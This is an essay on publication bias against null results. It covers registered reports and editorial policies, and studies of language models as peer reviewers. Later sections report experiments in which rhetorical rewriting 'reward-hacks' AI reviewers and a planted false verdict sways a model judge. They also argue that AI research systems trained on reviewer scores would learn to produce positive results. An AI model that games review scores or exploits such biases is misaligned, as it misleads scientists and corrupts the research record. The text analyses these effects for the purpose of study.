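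Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Estimating publication bias in meta‐analyses of peer‐reviewed studies*, examined 63 meta-analyses of at least 40 studies each. They estimated that a significant result in the expected direction was 1.17 times as likely to be published as any other result (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.47). The ratio was 0.83 for meta-analyses in *PLoS One*, 1.02 in top medical journals, 1.54 in top psychology journals and 4.70 in Metalab, an online database on child development. In about one meta-analysis in ten, significant results were more than three times as likely to be published. If 44% of all results were positive, a ratio of 1.54 would raise the positive share of published results only to 55%, while a ratio of 4.70 would raise it to 79%.

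Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, found mostly weak signs of bias in 3,042 meta-analyses from all disciplines. Whether a study appeared in a journal or only in a less formal source, such as a thesis, explained 1.2% of the variation in results, and the number of citations explained 0.5%. They concluded that bias was small overall and did not put science in jeopardy.

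The exception was that small studies reported larger effects, which explained about 27% of the variation. Selection for significance would produce this pattern. A study with 20 people in each group needs an effect of about 0.64 standard deviations to reach significance, whereas one with 200 per group needs only about 0.2. If null results go unreported, the small studies that remain will be those with large effects. Fanelli and colleagues note that there are also innocent explanations. For example, researchers with small samples may deliberately choose designs that produce large effects. Their study is therefore better evidence against the importance of the other biases than against selection.

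Other estimates of publication bias disagree. Van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen (2019), in *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, found no evidence of bias, but they could test only groups of studies with consistent results, which were 3.8% of the groups in psychology. Bartoš (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine*, drew on more than 68,000 meta-analyses and found much more bias. Correcting for selection reduced the median effect from 0.20 to 0.07 standard deviations in economics, from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine and from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology. Psychology had the highest share of positive papers in Fanelli's count, yet its effects shrank by 30%, less than the 46% in medicine. A field's share of positive papers is therefore a poor guide to how much its published effects are exaggerated.

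Meta-analyses that test for publication bias often don't find it. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* (2025) reports that 74 of 100 meta-analyses in business tested for publication bias, and 43% of those concluded that their sample had it.

### How both findings can be right

Counts of positive papers look at each paper's main hypothesis, while meta-analyses use whichever results bear on their own question. Often these are minor results that were reported in a table and that the authors did not need to be significant. Mathur and VanderWeele think including these "non-headline" results is one reason they found so little selection.

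The share of papers with a positive main result can be much larger than the share of all results that are positive. Suppose that every study tests five unrelated hypotheses, each with a 44% chance of a positive result, and that journals publish every study in full. Researchers write each paper around a hypothesis that worked, if there is one. The chance that all five fail is 0.56^5, or about 5.5%, so about 94% of papers will report a positive main result. A meta-analyst who collects every result will find that about 44% are positive and that positive results were no more likely to be published.

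Real hypotheses in one study are usually related, which would weaken the effect. But authors do sometimes present a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the results as if they had started with it. O’Mahony looked for this in 12 standard articles and 12 registered reports, and found some signs of it in the standard articles but none in the registered reports. In a registered report, the authors have already committed to a main hypothesis, so they can't choose it to fit the data.

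The samples also differ. Only popular topics accumulate 40 studies, and by then a null result may be interesting because it contradicts earlier papers. A null result on a question nobody else has studied lacks that appeal, and it would never enter a large meta-analysis even if a journal published it.

### How much referees could contribute

The referee experiments give a rough idea of how much of the gap referees could cause directly. Surgeons who refereed the antibiotic trial recommended the positive version 1.2 times as often as the no-difference version. Economists who rated short descriptions of studies judged publication about 1.3 times as likely when the result was significant. If journals applied the economists' ratio to a pool of studies that was 44% positive, 51% of the published studies would be positive. The social work journals in Epstein's experiment accepted the positive article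 nearly four times as often, and that ratio would give 75%, though a preference for confirming results probably accounts for part of the difference he found.

These figures overstate the lasting effect of referees, because many authors whose papers are rejected submit them elsewhere. They also leave out authors who act on what they expect referees to think. Published rates can't be used to distinguish those authors from ones who lose interest or who believe that readers want positive results. That last belief has some basis, since O'Mahony found that papers with more supported hypotheses got more citations, among registered reports as well as standard articles. An author who wants to be cited therefore has a reason to prefer a positive result even at a journal that has promised to publish the paper whatever the result.

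## Reviewing studies before their results are known

A journal can promise to publish a study regardless of its result only if it decides before anyone there has seen that result. Robert Rosenthal, who named the file drawer problem in 1979, proposed such a system in 1966. The first journal to try it was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, from 1976 to 1992, according to *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022). Registered reports in their current form date from 2013, when *Cortex* and two other psychology journals began to offer them. Chambers edits registered reports at several journals, including *Cortex*, and is one of the format's main advocates.

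### The two stages

At Stage 1 the authors submit a manuscript without results. It sets out the question, hypotheses, methods, sample size and analyses, and ideally what the authors will conclude from each possible outcome. Referees can still ask for changes to the design because nobody has run the study. If the editor is satisfied, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the study if the authors follow the plan and interpret the results responsibly. The authors then usually deposit the plan in an archive, sometimes under embargo, and carry out the study.

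At Stage 2 the authors submit their results and a discussion. Referees check whether the authors kept to the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen the question or the methods, even if they spot a flaw they missed at Stage 1, and the editor may not reject the paper because of its results. Authors can add analyses they thought of later if they label them as later additions. The journal can still reject a badly executed study, but only if it fails quality checks that the journal and the authors agreed on at Stage 1 and that don't depend on the main hypothesis. Such rejections are rare. At three journals where Chambers handles the format, there had been none when he and Tzavella wrote.

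In results-blind review, authors have usually finished the study but leave the results out of the manuscript until the journal has decided. At least 13 journals, mostly in psychology and management, offered this option by 2021. Results-blind review doesn't delay the research, but referees can no longer improve the design, and authors may already have p-hacked.

| | Referees see the result before deciding | Referees can improve the design | Authors can p-hack before review |
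|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results-blind review of a finished study | No | No | Yes |
| Registered report | No | Yes | No |

### What referees do without results

*Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) describes a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* for which four political scientists invited submissions without results in 2014. The editors received 19 manuscripts, nine of them plans for studies not yet carried out. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight manuscripts without review, and three of the remaining ten were eventually accepted. None of the three teams knew its results at the time.

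Referees declined 37% of 43 invitations, compared with the journal's usual 47%. The editors thought the reports were better than usual, and were surprised that referees focused more on theory and its connection to the design than on technical perfection. Referees also asked whether the authors knew enough about the countries they were studying, and objected to manuscripts that listed many hypotheses in the hope that one would work. But the editors were judging their own project, and they had no ordinary reviews of the same papers for comparison.

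Referees still thought about the results they couldn't see. They repeatedly asked whether a null result would advance the debate, and for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones, they thought it would not. Some found the theory implausible, so a null result would only confirm what they already believed. Others thought the experiment was too far removed from the theory for a null result to count against it. Some admitted the exercise had made them aware of how much they normally relied on strong findings.

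Hiding the result may not entirely remove a preference for positive results. Suppose two referees would each take a point off for a null result, and the study has a power of 0.8. A referee who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 expects a null result 27.5% of the time, and one who gives it a probability of 0.1 expects one 87.5% of the time. If they take off points in proportion to these probabilities, the first will take off about 0.3 points and the second about 0.9. Their preference for positive results has become a preference for hypotheses they already find plausible. This is less harmful to the published record, because the journal no longer selects among results once it has accepted a study, but it puts unfashionable ideas at a disadvantage.

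The evidence is mixed on whether referees are more generous when they don't see results. Mahoney's referees who saw no results recommended his paper about as warmly as those who saw results they agreed with. Chambers and Tzavella mention informal signs that journals reject fewer registered reports than ordinary articles, but that could be because referees can ask for a weak design to be fixed instead of rejecting it. In the political science experiment, referees were hardly lenient, since seven of the ten papers they read failed review.

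Journals in other fields have also tried early review. The *Journal of Development Economics* ran a pilot and made the option permanent in 2019, and *BMC Medicine* became the first medical journal to accept registered reports in 2017. The Scientist reported that *BMC Psychology* planned the first randomised trial of results-free review, beginning with a pilot. Yet in 2022 Chambers and Tzavella still listed a randomised test of registered reports among the open questions, and Nosek sought funding for one that year in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

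### Comparing finished articles

The most direct comparison of quality so far is a study by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). They asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each researcher read one registered report and one matched article, in random order. They rated eight features, such as the rigour of the methods, before reading the results, seven more after reading them, and a final four after reading the title and abstract.

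Registered reports did better on average on all 19 criteria. The gap was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but small and uncertain for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research. Chambers and Tzavella add that the advantage held among raters who were sceptical or neutral about the format.

Registered reports have far more null results than ordinary articles, so raters presumably saw more null results among the registered reports. If the raters penalised null results as referees in the experiments did, the penalty must have been smaller than the credit they gave for better studies. We can't tell whether the format made the studies better, because Soderberg and her colleagues did not assign studies to it at random, and authors may choose it for their most careful work. Using the same lead authors rules out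 differences between researchers, but not differences between one researcher's projects.

Reproducibility is another sign of quality, and it doesn't depend on raters' taste. Chambers and Tzavella cite a check of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code. Other researchers could reproduce the published results from the data for 57% of them, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier analysis. This comparison has the same weakness as Soderberg's.

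### Whether early review makes findings replicate

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested a narrower claim, that expert review before data collection makes replications more successful. It revisited ten of the Open Science Collaboration's replications whose designs the original authors had objected to beforehand. Only one of the ten had produced a significant result, and critics blamed bad designs.

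The new project ran two versions of each replication in several laboratories, with a total of 13,955 participants. One version used the earlier design, and the other used a design that experts, including original authors where possible, had reviewed and revised. For example, the revised version of one study of young children used pictures of frogs instead of caterpillars, and the revised version of another study recruited students at elite universities instead of online workers.

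Review made almost no difference. Ebersole and colleagues measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the unreviewed designs and 0.05 with the reviewed ones. Their two estimates of the average gain from review were 0.002 and 0.014, and the data rule out an average gain much above 0.05. Two of the ten reviewed versions gave significant results, and none of the unreviewed versions did. Only one of those two was significantly better than its unreviewed counterpart (p = 0.012). With ten comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 11% even if review has no effect.

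This is strong evidence against the critics' explanation for these ten studies, but weak evidence against registered reports, because reviewers can't help a good test detect an effect that doesn't exist. If the original findings were mostly false positives, reviewing the original studies before they were run might have prevented them, but *Many Labs 5* can't show whether it would have.

Advance acceptance may matter more than a preregistered plan. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. Their plans were public, but journals had not promised to publish them, so null results could still go unpublished. Registered reports combine a public plan with such a promise, and fewer than half of them report a positive result.

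### A statement to authors and referees

Journals can also ask referees to change their behaviour without hiding anything from them. In February 2015 the editors of eight health economics journals published a statement that sound studies on important questions have potential merit whether or not they reject the null hypothesis. The editors encouraged authors to submit such studies and promised to remind referees of the policy with each invitation to review. The American Society of Health Economists reproduces the text in its *Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*.

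In *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2020) measured what followed the editorial statement by collecting test statistics from five of the eight journals that joined it and two economics journals that had not. The table, from the 2019 working paper, gives the share of tests significant at the 5% level.

| | Published before the statement | Submitted before, published after | Submitted after |
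|---|---|---|---|
| Health economics journals | 55.5% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Comparison journals | 47.1% | 53.8% | 53.0% |

The share fell by about 12 points in the health journals and rose by about six in the two comparison journals, so the estimated effect is 18 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 33 points. The rise in the comparison journals accounts for a third of the estimate. That is weak evidence, because there are only two of them and Blanco-Perez and Brodeur chose one after registering their plan. But the two groups had moved in parallel in the year before the statement.

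The middle column is the most informative because it covers papers submitted before researchers could have read the statement. The share of significant results had already dropped in these papers, which suggests that editors and referees responded to the statement, although authors may also have restored null results while revising. Among papers submitted after the statement and accepted from 2017 onwards, the share fell further, to about 36%, as we would expect if authors gradually responded too.

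The statement may have moved null results between journals without increasing their number, if authors sent health journals papers they would otherwise have published elsewhere. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur checked this in 94 health economics working papers, where the share of significant tests fell from 44% in 2014 to 38% in 2018. They had no comparison group and had not planned the analysis in advance, so the drop is only weak evidence that researchers changed what they wrote.

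### Objections and replies

Critics of registered reports say that the format suits only research that tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Findley and colleagues received no qualitative submissions, such as case studies or ethnographies, though they tried to attract them. They point out that in much of this work, researchers develop the theory as they examine the evidence, so there is nothing to remove or register. Chambers and Tzavella agree that the format is not meant for purely exploratory work, but think it could help qualitative researchers where publication bias is a problem. Only 14 journals offered registered reports for qualitative research in 2021, and none had rules written for it.

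A related complaint is that referees can't reward a discovery they haven't seen. In Frankel and Kasy's model, surprising results are the most valuable to readers, but a journal accepts a registered report before anyone knows whether its results are surprising. Authors can report unexpected findings in a labelled section, but these can't help the paper get accepted. The four guest editors disagreed about how much this matters. Some welcomed a steady accumulation of careful tests, including tests of theories that failed, while others feared that authors would avoid big questions because a null answer would be hard to defend in advance.

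Delay is a more practical problem. Stage 1 review typically adds several months before the research can start, which is hard on people with short contracts. An ethics committee may also demand changes that send the plan back to the journal. Yet at *Cortex*, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of submitted registered reports, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary articles. Some funders and journals have reviewed proposals jointly to save a round of review. During the pandemic, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review COVID-19 plans within 24 to 48 hours. This shows that journals can shorten the wait in an emergency, but not that they could do so routinely.

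Authors can also depart from their plans. A team led by the psychologist Peter Clayson found 92 published papers on brain-wave research that had come from preregistered studies or registered reports. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 fully followed the registered plan. Clayson blamed lack of time more than dishonesty. His figures combine the two kinds of study, so they don't show how often authors of registered reports depart from plans that referees have approved. Readers can check this only if the plan is public. In 2018 only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted registered reports required plans to be public, but by 2021 87% of a larger group did.

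### How many researchers use it

In 2021, 295 journals offered registered reports, but only 81 had published a completed one, for a total of 483 articles. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* counted 278 journals offering them in July 2023, a tiny fraction of all academic journals. *Limited Evidence on Current Uptake of Registered Reports* (Armstrong and Rothman, 2025), a literature search presented in May 2025, found little evidence on how much psychologists use the format. In 2026, *Nature* opened the format to every discipline after publishing its first completed registered report, on how social-media algorithms affected users' perceptions during the 2024 US election (Research Information, *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*).

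The Center for Open Science says that use of registered reports remains limited, and that some researchers lack the confidence to write one or have a senior colleague who decides against it. Most journals that offer the format also keep ordinary review, so authors can use registered reports for their riskier studies and submit finished papers with positive results for ordinary review, where referees still favor those results.

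## Language models as reviewers of positive and negative results

Many referees now read papers with the help of a language model. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers that year. The conference banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of the reviewers with permission said they had used a model, as did 22.5% of those under the ban. Of the reviewers with permission, 36.5% admitted to a use that the rules forbade.

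*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 21% of the 2026 reviews at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. Such figures are rough. Kim and colleagues cite a test in which detectors often labelled human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them.

Letting reviewers use a language model made almost no difference to average scores at ICML (3.31 in one group and 3.32 in the other). Models may still treat positive and null results differently, because a preference that raised some papers' scores and lowered others' could leave the average unchanged. Many reviewers also used the models only to polish their own text.

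### Either side of the threshold

A direct test would repeat the orthopaedic experiment with a model in place of the surgeons, giving it the same manuscript once with a significant result and once with a null one. Hardly anyone seems to have tried this. The closest published test is a small one in which *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, two abstracts about whether coffee changes how fast people walk and asked which one a conference should accept. One study had 342 participants and a p-value of 0.05001, and the other had 212 participants and a p-value of 0.04999.

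GPT-4 chose the smaller, significant study in all three attempts. In the explanation that Liu and Shah reproduce, GPT-4 wrote that the p-values were very close and that the larger study might have more power, but that this didn't change the verdict. The two abstracts were identical except for the sample sizes and results. The larger study's advantage was that its sample size would make the standard error of its estimate about a fifth smaller.

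This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of abstracts and one model, and there is a one in eight chance of picking the significant study all three times at random. The prompt also asked for the paper with "the stronger results", which encourages a reader to treat significance as strength. GPT-4 did show some understanding of statistics on another pair. Both coffee studies in that pair had a p-value of 0.35, and one abstract claimed to have proved that coffee has no effect. GPT-4 rejected that abstract all three times and explained that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none.

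A much larger test measured how models interpret results, not how they score papers. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on summaries of invented studies that differed only in the p-value, running each version 100 times. In one summary, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the models had to say which drug gave a new patient the better chance of recovery. The answer should be the same whether the p-value is 0.049 or 0.051, because if no earlier studies exist, the probability that A is better is about one minus half the p-value, or roughly 97.5% in both cases.

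All five OpenAI models changed their answers at the threshold, and so did most of the others. Some models also failed a question to which the p-value was irrelevant. They were told that patients in one group lived 8.2 months on average and those in another 7.5, and were asked which group lived longer. In 1,566 of 3,000 trials with one wording of this question, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that there was no difference.

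In earlier studies, human researchers made the same mistake on the same questions, and statisticians made it somewhat less often. Both people and models did better when asked for a decision instead of a prediction. When asked which drug to recommend, several models chose A at every p-value.

McShane and colleagues added the American Statistical Association's principles to the prompt, including the one against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but the errors remained and arguably got worse. Claude 3 Haiku had answered the prediction question well without the principles, but once the prompt included them, its answers depended on whether the p-value passed the threshold. In a few extra trials, the models mentioned statistical significance in their explanations even when the summary gave no p-value.

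McShane and colleagues tested models that are now old. They ran most of their trials in 2024 and later added o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, which also changed its answers at the threshold. They doubted that larger models would do better, because the newest ones in their sample often didn't. But models have since become far better at mathematics and science, so someone needs to repeat the test before applying its results to the models that reviewers use now. Misreading a result also gives a reviewer a reason to mark it down, but doesn't mean the reviewer will. The economists who rated null studies as less precise made a similar mistake.

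### Confident and cautious wording

Newer and larger experiments change how a paper is written but not its results. Although they are indirect evidence about how models treat positive results, they show what current models respond to.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had accepted. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words and the confident ones 0.8. Six models then reviewed each version separately, on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two columns of the table give the share of papers for which only one of the two versions scored above 4.5, the experimenters' threshold for acceptance.

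| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores (confident, cautious) | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
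| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favoured the confident versions. Changing how native the English sounded made little difference to scores, so good prose alone doesn't explain the preference.

Most of the gap between the confident and cautious versions came from lower scores for the cautious ones. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions clearly above them. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues inserted hedges into the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect.

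Some of the penalty may be reasonable. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the original papers, which had 1.5 per thousand words, and a careful reader might take that as a sign that the authors doubted their findings. An automatic check of factual consistency also rated the cautious versions lowest, although removing the hedges before the check closed part of that gap.

The penalty for hedging matters for null results because they must be worded cautiously to be accurate. Researchers can say that they found no evidence of an effect, but not that there is none. Those with a significant result can write more boldly and still be accurate. A reviewer that marks down hedging would therefore tend to mark down carefully reported null results, but nobody has measured by how much.

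We can't compare these gaps directly with those in the human experiments, because those experiments changed the result and not the wording. But a small bias matters more when the scores contain little random error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If a confident version would on average score exactly at the cut-off, it has a 50% chance of acceptance, and a penalty of 0.4 points cuts that to about 21%. By the same kind of calculation, a one-point penalty from three human referees at the psychology conference cut the chance to 26%.

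Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confident wording, and its scores for the original papers also agreed best with human reviewers' scores. By the experimenters' measure, it agreed with the humans slightly better than they agreed with one another. A developer who chooses a reviewing model because it matches human scores therefore can't be sure it is unbiased. Some of the match could even come from preferences that the model and the humans share, as Cicchetti warned could happen when referees agree.

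### Playing up the evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested six writing features separately. They started with 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly across the range of human reviewers' ratings. Two models rewrote each paper in both directions on each feature, and five models reviewed the rewritten papers. With some further rewriting, this came to 4,200 manuscripts. The table shows the average change in the overall score from the original paper, again on a ten-point scale.

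| Feature | Version that played it up | Version that played it down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

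Emphasis on the evidence is the closest of the six to a positive result. One version drew more attention to the comparisons that the paper already reported, and the other played down the advantages they showed. The models gave the first version 6 or more, the score for an acceptable paper, 13 percentage points more often than the second. So they favoured papers that looked more successful even when the numbers were supposed to be the same.

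The gaps for evidence and novelty were also larger in the soundness and contribution scores than in the presentation score. A reviewer who simply liked the writing better would have raised the presentation score most. In this respect the models resembled the orthopaedic referees, who rated identical methods higher when the trial had a positive result.

The experimenters relied partly on instructing the rewriting models to keep the science unchanged. Their automatic checks covered things like references, equations and code, but the models could revise tables, captions and the interpretation of results. Some of the gap may therefore reflect changes in substance. Using many papers doesn't solve this, because the same kind of change could occur in all of them.

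Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the models did not become consistently less sensitive to the rewriting. The average gap for emphasis on the evidence rose from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one. A strict reviewer can therefore be as biased as a lenient one, which fits the failure of the statistical warnings.

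Two other studies give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the bachelor's thesis *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini scored abstracts about 2 points lower out of 100 without their numbers, and about 1.6 points higher when he added numbers to abstracts that had none. But the added numbers were invented, so those abstracts made claims that the originals did not. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of several rounds of writing and reviewing, model reviewers undervalued critical work by human authors, partly because of how the critical discussion was framed. Papers about failed methods are likely to contain a lot of critical discussion.

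The experiment by Li and colleagues also shows that a direct test would be cheap. They spent $29,165.89 to rewrite the papers and collect 42,396 reviews, about 69 cents per review. At that rate, showing 120 papers to five models, once with a significant result and once with a null one, would take 1,200 reviews and cost around $800. Changing the figures, tables and discussion to fit each result would be the harder part. The experimenters would also need new papers, since the training data of recent models may include the fabricated manuscripts from published experiments.

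### Generous scores

Language models tend to rate papers higher than human reviewers do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 ICLR paper reviews written by Meta's Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 (23%) by people. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that reviews written with AI help at ICLR 2024 gave higher scores, and that borderline papers with such a review were more likely to be accepted.

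Models differ a lot in how highly they score papers. In the wording experiment, Qwen3 VL gave versions of the same papers average scores of around 8, while GPT-5.5 gave them around 3.6.

Generous scoring can raise the scores of significant and null papers equally, so it is not itself a preference for positive results, but it can hide one. Gemma3 scored the confident version higher nearly six times as often as it scored the cautious version higher, yet this changed almost no decisions because nearly every paper was far above the cut-off. The orthopaedic experiment had a similar problem, since almost every referee recommended the positive version.

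### Probabilities for hypotheses

Measuring confirmation preference in a model requires knowing what the model expected before it read the paper. No published study seems to have given models two versions of a paper, one supporting the common view and one contradicting it, and compared the scores. In related work in biology, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured how models' stated probabilities change as evidence comes in (*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*).

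A typical hypothesis in their test was that a given drug makes a given gene less active in a given line of cancer cells. The model received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that a direct experiment, whose result it did not receive, had supported the hypothesis. Direct experiments had supported half of the hypotheses. The other two parts of the test used experiments that switch genes off and studies that link genetic variants to human traits.

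The leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Given a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, they gave the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time. But their probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Overall, the models did no better than a forecaster who answers 50% every time.

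A model can rank hypotheses well and still score badly on the accuracy of its probabilities. Suppose it gives every true hypothesis a probability of 20% and every false one 5%. Its ranking is perfect, but it rates every true hypothesis as probably false.

Igoe and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, while the model with the perfect ranking would average 0.32.

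The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually hold. If a forecaster thinks the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, and the squared term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest for an honest forecast. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 0.9 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Many plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

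Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, with strictly proper scoring rules. One version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and gave the true hypothesis the higher probability 82% of the time. Two versions trained to state a probability in text were better calibrated but ranked hypotheses less well. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three kinds of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

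This method needs a known answer to check against, and a review form doesn't provide one for "soundness" or "contribution". It could work for a narrower question, such as how likely a finding is to replicate, if someone later repeats the study.

### Overreaction and outside cues

The untrained models also changed their probabilities by more than the results justified. Suppose a model moves from 50% to 80% after one experiment, so its odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. If the evidence justified only half of that shift on a logarithmic scale, the odds should have gone to 2:1, or 67%. A reviewer that makes this mistake would be too impressed by one significant experiment and too discouraged by one null result. The order in which the models saw the results also affected their probabilities.

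On average, the models' confidence in a hypothesis rose after supporting results and fell after contrary ones. This is evidence against an extreme confirmation preference, in which results that contradict a model's initial view don't change it. Detecting a milder preference, in which such results change the view less than they should, would require comparing models that began with different views of the same hypothesis.

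The models' starting views may also come from the prompt. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two model judges checked whether a computer agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. Both confirmed that all 200 had arrived. But one had received a false verdict, supposedly from an expert's earlier screening. That judge scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. An editor's remark that most of the field doubts a finding might influence a model reviewer in the same way, even if the model can check the data.

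If many reviewers consult the same model, its confirmation preference will not average out across reviews. Human reviewers who believe a claim can offset those who doubt it, but a single model in effect leans one way on each question, so its preference biases all of those reviews in the same direction.

### Reasons to expect a preference, and reasons not to

Models learn from a literature in which most papers report positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that model reviewers may therefore lack the background needed to recognise flawed work, and suggests testing whether they improve when the prompt includes failed studies. This is still a hypothesis, and the biology experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If models had learned the success rate of published papers, we would expect them to be too optimistic about new hypotheses, but the leading models' probabilities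 were mostly too low. Low probabilities may have been a sensible starting point, because most drugs do not affect most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

A model can learn what human referees reward more directly by training on published reviews, which conferences such as ICLR release along with the papers. The habit of mentioning significance when no p-value is present seems to come from researchers' own writing. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can bias them toward answers that please people. That could explain generous scores, but not why a model would favour significant results over null ones.

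On the other hand, a model has no career, rivals or theory of its own to defend. If referees' bias depends on how personally involved they feel, as Abramowitz and his colleagues thought, a model should show less preference for belief-confirming results than a human specialist. But personal stakes can't fully explain the human preference, because economists gave lower ratings to null results in short descriptions of studies they had no connection with.

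Instructions are a second possible safeguard, but they failed in the tests by McShane and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Hiding the result is more promising. A human referee who has read that a trial failed can't forget it before grading the methods. A model can score the methods from a copy without the results, abstract or discussion, and then read the whole paper in a fresh session to judge its contribution. A journal could do this even for finished studies, though it would need a second review, and the result could not affect the methods score. The result could still affect the judgment of contribution, and the model might still favour hypotheses it finds plausible, as human referees do when they can't see the results.

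## What a system rewarded with review scores would learn to produce

Some developers already use scores from language-model reviewers to revise, select or train on the papers that AI research systems write. If those scores include extra points for positive or belief-confirming results, the system will learn to produce such results as well as good research.

### The score as a reward

A simple model of a review score is

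score = *s* + *aP* + *bG* + ε

where *s* is the soundness of the study, ε is random error, and *a* and *b* are the bonuses for a positive and an agreeable result, as before. *P* is 1 if the result is positive and *G* is 1 if it agrees with the reviewer's beliefs, and otherwise they are 0. Averaging *n* reviews divides the typical random error by √*n* and leaves

*s* + *aP* + *bm*

where *m* is the fraction of reviewers whose beliefs the result confirms.

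At the psychology conference, the significant abstract scored about one point higher, and individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points. At those values, if two equally sound papers get one review each, the null paper outscores the positive one about 40% of the time. That falls to 33% with three reviews each and to less than 1% with 100. A developer who paid for more reviews to make the reward fairer would therefore penalize null results more consistently.

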